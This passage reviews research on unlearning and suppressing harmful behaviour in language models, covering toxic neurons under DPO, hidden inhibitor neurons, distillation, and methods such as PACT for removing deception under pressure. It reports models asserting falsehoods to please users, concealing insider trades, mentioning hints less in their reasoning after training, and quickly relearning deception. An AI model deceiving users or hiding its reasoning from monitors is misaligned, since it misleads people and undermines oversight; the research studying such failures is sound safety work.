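More direct evidence comes from comparing a model's internal workings before and after training. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this for DPO and toxic language in GPT-2 Medium. They studied the part of each layer that consists of 4,096 units called neurons. The output of this part is a sum:

```
output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) · vᵢ
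```

Here x is a token's representation. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to x, and a value vector v, which it adds to the representation. The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into values close to zero.

The researchers trained a probe to detect toxic text and looked for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Several of these vectors raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the model's last-layer representations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that the vector's direction contributed to toxic output.

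They then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, although no parameter had changed much and the toxic value vectors were still there. The neurons carrying those vectors responded less because many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset, a consistent shift in x away from those neurons' keys.

If this account is right, making those neurons respond more easily should bring the toxicity back. The researchers tested this by multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about the same as before DPO, and perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same. This is strong evidence of suppression, because the edit only rescaled weights and gave the model no toxic examples to learn from.

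They suggest that the changes were small and widespread because DPO discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point. If so, this restraint has an effect similar to the retain set's, but they didn't test the explanation by removing the restraint.

### A correction from four models

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found this account incomplete. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and added Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. In each original model, they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting them to their activity levels after DPO. If reduced activity in toxic neurons were the main cause of DPO's effect, this should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity. It reproduced 24% of the drop on GPT-2, 16.5% on Mistral, and only about 3% on Llama and Gemma.

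The rest of the effect came from slight changes across the whole network. After DPO, a little over half of the neurons contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, which produced a net reduction. The helpful changes included lower activity in neurons that promote toxic language and higher activity in neurons that suppress it.

When the researchers copied only the helpful changes into the original models, toxicity fell further than under DPO on GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far on the other two models. This is less surprising given that they had chosen neurons that changed in the helpful direction, but it still shows that a few toxic neurons don't explain most of what DPO does.

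Both studies found that DPO barely altered the value vectors. Yang and colleagues describe pretrained harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked", and suggest that this may be unavoidable if the quality of a model's language is to be preserved. Their evidence for masking is weaker than that from the GPT-2 experiment, because they didn't restore toxicity in the larger models by reversing the changes. The location of the change may also depend on the behaviour, since experiments on deception, which the next section covers, found a shift in late layers.

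### Neurons that start to inhibit

Both studies examined DPO, which has preferred responses to learn from. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside models after GA, NPO and RMU as well, though their target was knowledge. They wanted Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B to forget facts about celebrities, such as the country a person comes from. For each neuron, they estimated its influence on the answer to be forgotten:

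```
influence = h · ∂P/∂h
```

Here h is the neuron's activity and P is the probability of the answer. A neuron with a positive influence supports the answer, and one with a negative influence inhibits it. If training removes a fact, the positive influences should shrink, but if training hides the fact, they can stay while new negative ones appear.

The second pattern was dominant across the methods, with negative influence growing more than positive influence shrank. The researchers call the new inhibitors *spurious unlearning neurons*. After training with GA and a retain loss, these neurons appeared mostly in the parts of the model that control which earlier tokens it draws on, where they could stop it from connecting a person's name to the fact. The influence score estimates the effect of very small changes in activity, so it can't show exactly what would happen if a neuron were switched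 off.

Their comparison of the probabilities of the right answer and a random wrong one at intermediate layers supports the same conclusion. If a model had no information about the answer, the right one should be more probable about half the time. After GA with a retain loss, it was more probable only about 20% of the time in some of the later layers. To rank the right answer lower so consistently, the model must still have information that distinguishes it from the wrong ones.

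They then retrained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on the rest. They used only questions the models had got wrong after unlearning, so accuracy started at 0%, while random guessing among the three options would give 33%. In models unlearned with GA, retraining raised accuracy to 68% for Llama and 53% for Qwen.

Their own method, SSIUU, penalises changes in negative influences during unlearning. With this penalty, accuracy after the same retraining was 15% on Llama and 5% on Qwen, with no sign of recovery. But NPO without the penalty reached only 18% on Llama and 23% on Qwen. The forget set was only 5% of 664 questions, so a few answers could change these figures noticeably.

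### Blocking the inhibitors

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to both kinds of target in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*. They test "specific knowledge erasure" with the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. In their "safe output control" task, the model should refuse harmful requests combined with jailbreak prompts.

Their method, FDCU, restricts which weights unlearning can change. It gives each weight a score like the one Orgad and colleagues used, but with the sign reversed, so a positive score means the weight supports the harmful output. Weights with a score of zero or below can barely change, which makes it hard for them to become inhibitors. A second restriction limits how much the weights that matter for ordinary text can change.

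The table shows results for Llama 3 8B immediately after unlearning and after retraining. In the knowledge columns, lower accuracy is better and guessing gives 25%. In the last column, a higher refusal rate is better.

| Method | Biology accuracy | Cybersecurity accuracy | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 79.6% → 70.7% |
| GA | 37.6% → 52.4% | 35.4% → 59.6% | 86.9% → 78.6% |
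| ELM | 32.2% → 41.2% | 27.2% → 38.5% | 92.7% → 81.3% |
| SSIUU | 33.5% → 35.2% | 33.2% → 35.6% | 92.8% → 88.7% |
| CIR | 32.4% → 33.4% | 27.9% → 27.1% | 93.0% → 91.5% |
| FDCU | 31.9% → 32.5% | 27.3% → 27.4% | 93.9% → 91.7% |

GA failed badly on the knowledge task, where retraining on a fifth of the forget set raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points. On the refusal task, retraining lowered the refusal rate on Llama by about 9 points for both GA and the original model, which had unlearned nothing. On the other two models, GA's refusal rate fell by about 22 points, from 79.6% to 57.7% on Qwen2.5 3B and from 84.3% to 62.8% on Qwen3 8B, while the original models' rates fell by 8.1 and 10.5 points. FDCU's rate on these two models fell only from 91.0% to 88.6% and from 89.1% to 87.9%.

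To test whether blocking new inhibitors was responsible, the researchers removed only that restriction and repeated the refusal task on Qwen2.5 3B. Without the restriction, the model refused 90.5% of the time after unlearning, almost as often as with it. After retraining, it refused only 81.2% of the time, about 7 points less than with the restriction, so the restriction did help on this model.

CIR also gets a durable result, without blocking inhibitors. It removes from each update the components that a model's representations share across many texts. On Qwen2.5 3B, it kept a refusal rate of 89.5% after retraining, slightly higher than FDCU's. On the knowledge questions, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other after retraining for all three models. But FDCU uses CIR's forget loss for that task, and the researchers report testing FDCU without the restriction on inhibitors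 only for refusals, so these results don't show how much blocking inhibitors helps with knowledge.

The two tasks also overlap more than their names suggest. For the refusal task, the researchers built the forget set by generating descriptive statements about the subjects of harmful instructions, so it contains information as well as behaviour. They describe the retraining data for this task both as part of the forget set and as benign data, which makes it hard to say what kind of attack the models resisted. The attack was also mild, because it made only three passes over the data and changed only a small set of added weights.

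### Copying a model that never learned

The forget loss may fail because it only trains the model to give a different output. A more precise target might work better, ideally the output of an oracle, a model that never saw the unwanted material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether matching the oracle's output is enough for unlearning.

They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. They then used *distillation*, training the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. For comparison, they also distilled the oracle into a network with random weights.

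Judging by its output, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained all three models on Korean text for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the other two. The fresh network learned about as slowly as the oracle. The results were similar when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

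Training a model to copy the output of one that lacks a skill doesn't remove the skill, even when the copy is almost perfect. The result depends on the starting weights. The bilingual model only had to stop using its Korean, while the fresh network started with no Korean and learned only from the oracle's output.

Developers don't normally have an oracle, so as an imperfect substitute the researchers also applied an ordinary unlearning method to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a fresh network. This network relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model it was distilled from, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained without Korean. The results depended on how well the initial unlearning worked. In the arithmetic experiment, the model was only 62% accurate on addition and subtraction after RMU, compared with 80% after a method that trains the model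 towards uniform guessing, and distillation after RMU also gave less protection.

Training a fresh network is expensive. A cheaper version called UNDO damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

```
damaged weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise
```

The weights are unchanged when α is 0 and completely random when α and β are both 1. Intermediate values trade robustness against the computation needed for repair. At its strongest setting in the small experiments, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

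The method did less well on a more realistic problem. On Gemma 2 2B, it made hazardous knowledge from WMDP harder to relearn, but lowered MMLU accuracy by nearly five points on average. Some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers think the repair was too short, since they could distil on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used.

The skills in these experiments were all ones that a model can do without. A harmful response relies on skills that a model needs, such as chemistry, fluent English and the form of a set of instructions, and a fresh network would still learn these from its teacher's harmless output. It might lack the habit of helping with crimes, but it would have most of what it needs to learn that habit quickly. Similarly, in the experiments with filtered pretraining data, filtering gave good protection against hazardous biology but little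 against harmful behaviour.

### How far the explanation extends to knowledge

A model can lower the forget loss by recognising a prompt and blocking the response, whether the developer wants to remove a behaviour or information. This fits Shankar and colleagues' review, which classifies most gradient-based unlearning methods as behavioural suppression. They found that methods estimating the influence of particular data occasionally went further and partly weakened the model's internal representations.

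A method can also train blocking and forgetting separately. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) does this for models that handle images as well as text, with one part of training for refusal and another for forgetting the knowledge. Without the forgetting part, the model still refused reliably, but it picked the forgotten answer more often when forced to choose from a list. With both parts, its accuracy on four-option questions was 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

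The two kinds of target differ most in how much the retain set protects them. The birth year of an invented person has no other use, so the retain set doesn't need to protect it. Deeb and Roger found that two of three methods left little trace of such facts. A behaviour target usually concerns information that the model should keep, so the better the retain set protects that information, the more the model retains of what it needs to produce the harmful response. Hazardous biology falls between these cases, because some of it overlaps with what a medical student has to know.

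Models also represent harmful requests similarly whatever their subject, and this similarity is an unusually good cue. Separate facts share no such property, although a model can use the form of the question as a cue, as in the case of the author from Kuwait City.

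## Behaviours that must go while the knowledge stays

Tang and Khanna designed an unlearning method for models that know the truth but say otherwise under pressure, like the one that agreed with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They call a statement deceptive if the model asserts something it doesn't hold to be true, judged by its answers when nobody is pressuring it, so honest mistakes don't count. The method has to break a link between a kind of context and a false answer, which a developer can't do by lowering the probability of any single text.

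### The same question with and without pressure

Each item in their forget set contains one question in two contexts, one neutral and one that pressures the model to say something false, along with the model's own response in each. They keep an item only if the answer changes between contexts, which usually means that the model answers correctly in the neutral context and asserts the false claim under pressure.

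Tang and Khanna worked with two open models from early 2025, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1), which both write out their reasoning before they answer. In most items, the pressure comes from a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's message) that makes pleasing the user the model's main goal. The other items come from MASK, an honesty benchmark that gives the model a role with a reason to lie, such as a spokesperson protecting a drug company's image.

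In one of R1's items, the system prompt said that the model would be penalised for contradicting the user. The user asked which Australian town, now a city, the Japanese bombed in February 1942, and suggested Sydney. R1 replied that this was absolutely correct, citing the submarine attack on Sydney Harbour, which took place at the end of May. When the researchers removed the system prompt and the suggestion, R1 answered "Darwin" and gave the date of the raid, 19 February. Because the answer changed, they put the item in the forget set. R1's reasoning under pressure never mentioned Darwin, so a filter that searched the reasoning for the correct answer would have missed this item.

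The filter kept 17.6% of about 7,300 candidate user-pleasing items for R1 and 36.5% for QwQ. Each model's forget set therefore consists of its own failures, and the researchers trained each model on 500 items.

### Lowering the probability of the false answer

The researchers first tried existing methods on these items. The table compares two of these methods with the original models and with PACT, which the researchers developed. Each cell lists R1 first, then QwQ. The questions were new to the models, and an item counted as deceptive if any of three responses asserted the false claim. A language model audited these judgements.

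| Training | Deceptive | Correct under pressure | Secrets kept, of 30 | System-prompt instructions followed | Reasoning mentions the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.4% / 66.6% | 6.7% / 4.9% | 28 / 27 | 82.4% / 94.2% | 91% / 99.8% |
| NPO | 25.0% / 2.5% | 19.2% / 22.4% | 25 / 18 | 82.6% / 96.6% | 76% / 99.9% |
| Copying neutral responses | 2.5% / 0.7% | 53.3% / 75.9% | 2 / 2 | 54.8% / 74.8% | 14% / 34% |
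| PACT | 2.5% / 1.0% | 45.8% / 68.9% | 25 / 28 | 81.4% / 93.6% | 98% / 99% |

NPO, which makes the pressured response less likely, left half of R1's deception in place. After NPO, QwQ answered about 73% of the questions correctly in the neutral context but only 22% under pressure, so the method looks successful on QwQ only if correct answers are ignored. In 20 of 25 audited responses, QwQ dropped the false claim but kept the flattering tone, for instance by telling the user that their guess was very close. NPO had shifted probability to a similar response, as in the earlier example with four tokens.

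A different setting of NPO did much better on QwQ, with 54% correct answers under pressure and hardly any deception. On R1, the same setting produced fluent but meaningless text about correcting earlier corrections. DPO with the neutral response preferred reduced deception to 2.5% on R1 and 5.5% on QwQ, but lowered R1's MMLU accuracy by almost six points.

### Copying the neutral answer

Another option is to train the model to answer the pressured prompt with the response it gave without pressure. In the Sydney item, the prompt contains the demand to please and the wrong suggestion, and the training text is the reasoning that led to Darwin. Tang and Khanna call this counterfactual distillation. It removed nearly all the deception and raised accuracy under pressure to about the same level as in the neutral context.

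As a side effect, training on the neutral responses also taught the model to respond as though the context weren't there, which Tang and Khanna call *context blindness*. The model had written those responses without seeing the pressure, so they never mention it. When a system prompt gave the model the role of a friend who was in on a surprise, it often replied as an uninvolved assistant and listed the surprise among the possibilities. It kept 2 of 30 secrets. QwQ had always obeyed an instruction to use no commas, but after the training it obeyed 20% of the time. The usual tests don't detect this problem because their questions come without a system prompt, and scores on MMLU and school mathematics barely moved.

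Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had already found one symptom of this in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They used almost the same method to stop models from following a hint towards a wrong answer. Afterwards, when a hint did change a model's answer, the model was much less likely to mention the hint, which is a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

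Their alternative leaves the wording of the response alone and matches only how often the model gives the suggested answer. The model writes many responses with the hint and many without it, and reinforcement learning then rewards each response to the hinted prompt by:

```
reward = −(rate with hint − rate without hint) × (1 if the response follows the hint, else 0, minus rate with hint)
```

If the model gives the hinted answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% of the time without it, a response that follows the hint gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. On kinds of hint not used in training, this reduced hint-following at least as well as copying did, and the models mentioned the hints about as often as before or more often. On the trained kind of hint, though, one of the two models mentioned it less.

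### Registering the pressure and declining it

Pressure-aware counterfactual training (PACT) keeps the neutral reasoning and answer but puts a short acknowledgement in front. In the Sydney item, the new opening would note that the system prompt demands agreement and that the user suggests Sydney, then resolve to work the question out on its merits. The second part of the method is a retain set of 390 harmless tasks that also depend on a system prompt, such as following a format, playing a character or keeping a secret. The training text for these is the original model's own responses:

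```
PACT loss = − average of log p(acknowledgement + neutral reasoning and answer | pressured prompt)
            − average of log p(original response | harmless task with a system prompt)
```

PACT removed about as much deception as copying did, and context use stayed close to the original level. Neither half of the method was enough alone. With only the acknowledgement, QwQ nearly always mentioned the user in its reasoning but kept just 9 secrets. With only the retain set, it kept 26 secrets but mentioned the user in its reasoning 40% of the time.

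The PACT loss has no term that lowers the probability of the false answer. PACT uses deceptive responses only to help select the questions and trains only on good responses, so it is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to the negative-only training that Yao and colleagues proposed. The selection may also matter little. When Tang and Khanna applied counterfactual distillation to unfiltered items, deception fell to 3.3% on R1 and 0.3% on QwQ, much as it did with the filter. The strict filter is still useful for recording where a model's answers contradict its beliefs.

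The model's own reasoning mattered more. Training on reference answers without reasoning also removed the deception, but it taught the models to skip their reasoning on other tasks, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 94% to 37% in one model and to 76% in the other.

PACT does make the models less willing to agree with a user who is right. On questions a model couldn't answer by itself, agreement with a correct suggestion fell from about 80% to between 25% and 30%. Tang and Khanna see this as a change of policy rather than blindness, because a model with no answer of its own can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, since R1's agreement with a correct user also fell, from 96% to 77%, on questions it could answer correctly without help.

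*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports the same drawback in four related methods, including copying and rate matching, on two smaller models. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". After training, correct hints had lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This isn't surprising, because the training objectives reward a model for ignoring the hint. In training, the hint always came before the question, and most of the methods worked much less well when it came after the answer options.

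Tang and Khanna saw better transfer, though they tested counterfactual distillation rather than PACT. The model deceived far less than before when the instructions were worded differently, and when the pressure came from the user's message with no system prompt. When playing a role, as in the drug-company example, it lied about facts about half as often on new MASK questions. In a simulation where the model trades shares and receives an insider tip, it made fewer illegal trades but was no less likely to conceal those it made.

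### How easily the deception comes back

Tang and Khanna then trained the unlearned models on deceptive responses, one per step. Ten steps undid most of PACT's effect. The share of items that automatic text matching flagged as deceptive rose from 6.8% to 78.6% on R1, above the original model's 63.1%, and from 2.9% to 59.3% on QwQ. Responses to new questions worked about as well as responses from the forget set, so an attacker wouldn't need the developer's data.

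For comparison, the researchers gave the same ten examples to the original models and looked only at questions on which those models had resisted pressure. The models now gave in on 31% (R1) and 44% (QwQ) of them. The much higher rates in the unlearned models suggest that they had a head start in relearning the behaviour, which is what a relearning test is meant to detect. However, the original models were probably harder to sway on these questions than on the average question, since they had already resisted pressure on them. A better baseline would be a model that had never learned to please users in this way.

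Ordinary training did little damage. After 100 steps on the models' own honest answers to related questions, the flagged share rose by about one percentage point, to 2.2% on QwQ and 5.8% on R1. The test was mild because the training text was itself honest, and the researchers ran it on models trained by counterfactual distillation, not PACT.

Tang and Khanna also examined the distilled models' internal representations. After unlearning, a probe could still tell pressured prompts from neutral ones at least 93% of the time, so the "blind" models still represented the context internally. The average difference between the representations of the two kinds of prompt gives a direction associated with pressure. Unlearning hardly changed this direction in an early layer. In layer 56, near the end of the network, it moved the position of pressured prompts along the original direction from +176 to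 −171 on QwQ and from +210 to −126 on R1.

This looks like a late correction that cancels the effect of the pressure, which would explain why a few steps of training could reverse it. The evidence is weaker than that from the GPT-2 experiment on toxicity, because measuring a shift doesn't show that it causes the honest answers. It also doesn't show which weights produced the shift, since a change in an early layer can have its largest effect much later. When Gupta and colleagues copied weights from trained models into the originals, they found that the weights responsible were often in earlier layers, before the attention heads that carry a hint to the answer. The trained models still used those heads, and resetting them to their values without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by the hint.

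### The cost of making it last

Tang and Khanna simulated the attack during unlearning to make the change more durable. Before each update, the program takes 16 temporary training steps towards a deceptive response. It computes the change that would make the attacked model honest again, then applies that change to the model as it was before the attack. Each update takes about ten times as much computation as it would without the simulated attack.

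With this addition to counterfactual distillation, ten deceptive examples raised the flagged share to only 4.0% on QwQ and 10.7% on R1. The protection didn't extend far beyond the simulated attack. Twenty-five examples raised the share to 85.7% on QwQ, and ten examples at triple the attacker's learning rate raised it to 72.9% on QwQ and 49.5% on R1.

Hardening also made context blindness worse in most respects. With hardening instead of distillation on the same data, the share of QwQ's reasoning that mentioned the user fell from 31% to 7%, and QwQ kept 2 secrets instead of 20. R1 kept more secrets, 12 instead of 5, but both models followed fewer instructions in the system prompt. The researchers haven't yet combined the hardening with PACT, whose retain set might limit this damage.

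### Unlearning flattery

Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, used a method closer to ordinary unlearning. They took 400 prompts in which users describe themselves and their opinions, then ask a question about politics or language research. They added an instruction such as "You are a sycophant", collected the model's fawning responses, and paired these with the original prompts. The forget set contains flattery that the model produced on request, whereas Tang and Khanna used false answers to questions the model could answer. A matching retain set contains responses written under the opposite instruction, so this method also has examples of better behaviour.

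Their change to NPO concerns the opening words. Flattering responses often start with a stock phrase such as "You are absolutely right!", and these first tokens had an outsized influence on the updates. A model could lower the loss by dropping the phrase and flattering the user in the rest of the response. The new method, p-NPO, gives the opening less weight:

```
weighted loss = Σ wₜ · (−log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)) / Σ wₜ
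p-NPO loss    = −(2/β) · average of log σ(β · weighted loss)

w = 0.05 for the first token, 0.1 for tokens 2 to 15, and 1 for the rest
```

In a response of 100 tokens, the first 15 get less than 2% of the total weight instead of 15%. Unlike NPO, the formula doesn't compare the model with its starting version. This feature comes from SimNPO, a variant of NPO that weights all tokens equally.

On 29,651 further opinion questions, Llama 3 8B originally chose the user's preferred answer 90% of the time, averaged over three subjects. After p-NPO, it did so 49% of the time, close to the 45% expected from guessing. The rate also fell on philosophy questions, though philosophy wasn't in the training data. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell only from 91% to 77%. Neither model's general abilities changed much. SimNPO reached 50% on Llama and 79% on Qwen, so the new weights contributed very little to these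 results.

These are mostly questions of opinion, so the scores don't show whether a model tells the truth when it knows the answer. A separate test of 1,000 factual questions measured how often the model adopted a wrong answer suggested by the user. The rate fell from 41.0% to 38.7% on Llama and from 63.6% to 56.5% on Qwen, while agreement with correct suggestions stayed the same. Tang and Khanna's distillation did far better on similar questions with no system prompt, reducing false agreement from 16.9% to 3.9% on R1 and from 8.8% to zero on QwQ. The models and scoring differ, but the gap is plausible because Ling and colleagues trained against an exaggerated style, which a model can give up while still accepting a user's wrong date.

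The creativity in their title refers mainly to short stories. A small model trained to predict readers' votes scored the unlearned model's stories above the original's 88% of the time for Llama and 70% of the time for Qwen. Ling and colleagues say they haven't established that less flattery caused the improvement. They evaluated flattery, creativity and general ability, but not how easily further training would bring the flattery back.

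### Whether knowing about bad conduct helps to control it

PACT's acknowledgement has the model recognise the pressure before declining it. Some evidence suggests that familiarity with bad conduct is useful more generally. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts some of the model's internal activity away from a toxicity direction as it writes, without changing the weights.

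The table shows toxicity on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen first and then RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |

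The model trained on 4chan data started out more toxic but was less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues argue that when a network has limited room, rare features share directions with unrelated ones. In a toy network, a feature overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data grew. A model trained on plenty of abuse may therefore represent toxicity more separately, so that a developer can suppress it with less effect on anything else. Probes did detect toxicity more accurately in a model trained with 25% 4chan data, though only by about one percentage point on average.

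The benefit of adding toxic data peaked at around 10% for steering and 10–15% for DPO, though the best amount for a large model could be quite different. Under strong steering, an automated jailbreak attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the model trained with 4chan data and 46% against the clean one, a difference of only 15 prompts.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found mixed support in larger models with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied what the models read about AI systems, then asked them to choose between good and bad actions in invented scenarios. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model that had read little about AI and 51% for one given extra documents about AIs misbehaving. After identical post-training, the model given the extra bad examples did better than the ordinary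 one, as Li and colleagues' results would suggest. But adding bad examples only late in pretraining could leave a model worse even after post-training.

Documents about AIs behaving well had a much larger effect, reducing bad choices to 9% before post-training. Many of them describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so they contain both the action and the reason for rejecting it. PACT's training text has much the same form.

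O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the benefit of bad data is limited to tendencies of this kind and doesn't extend to precise technical knowledge.
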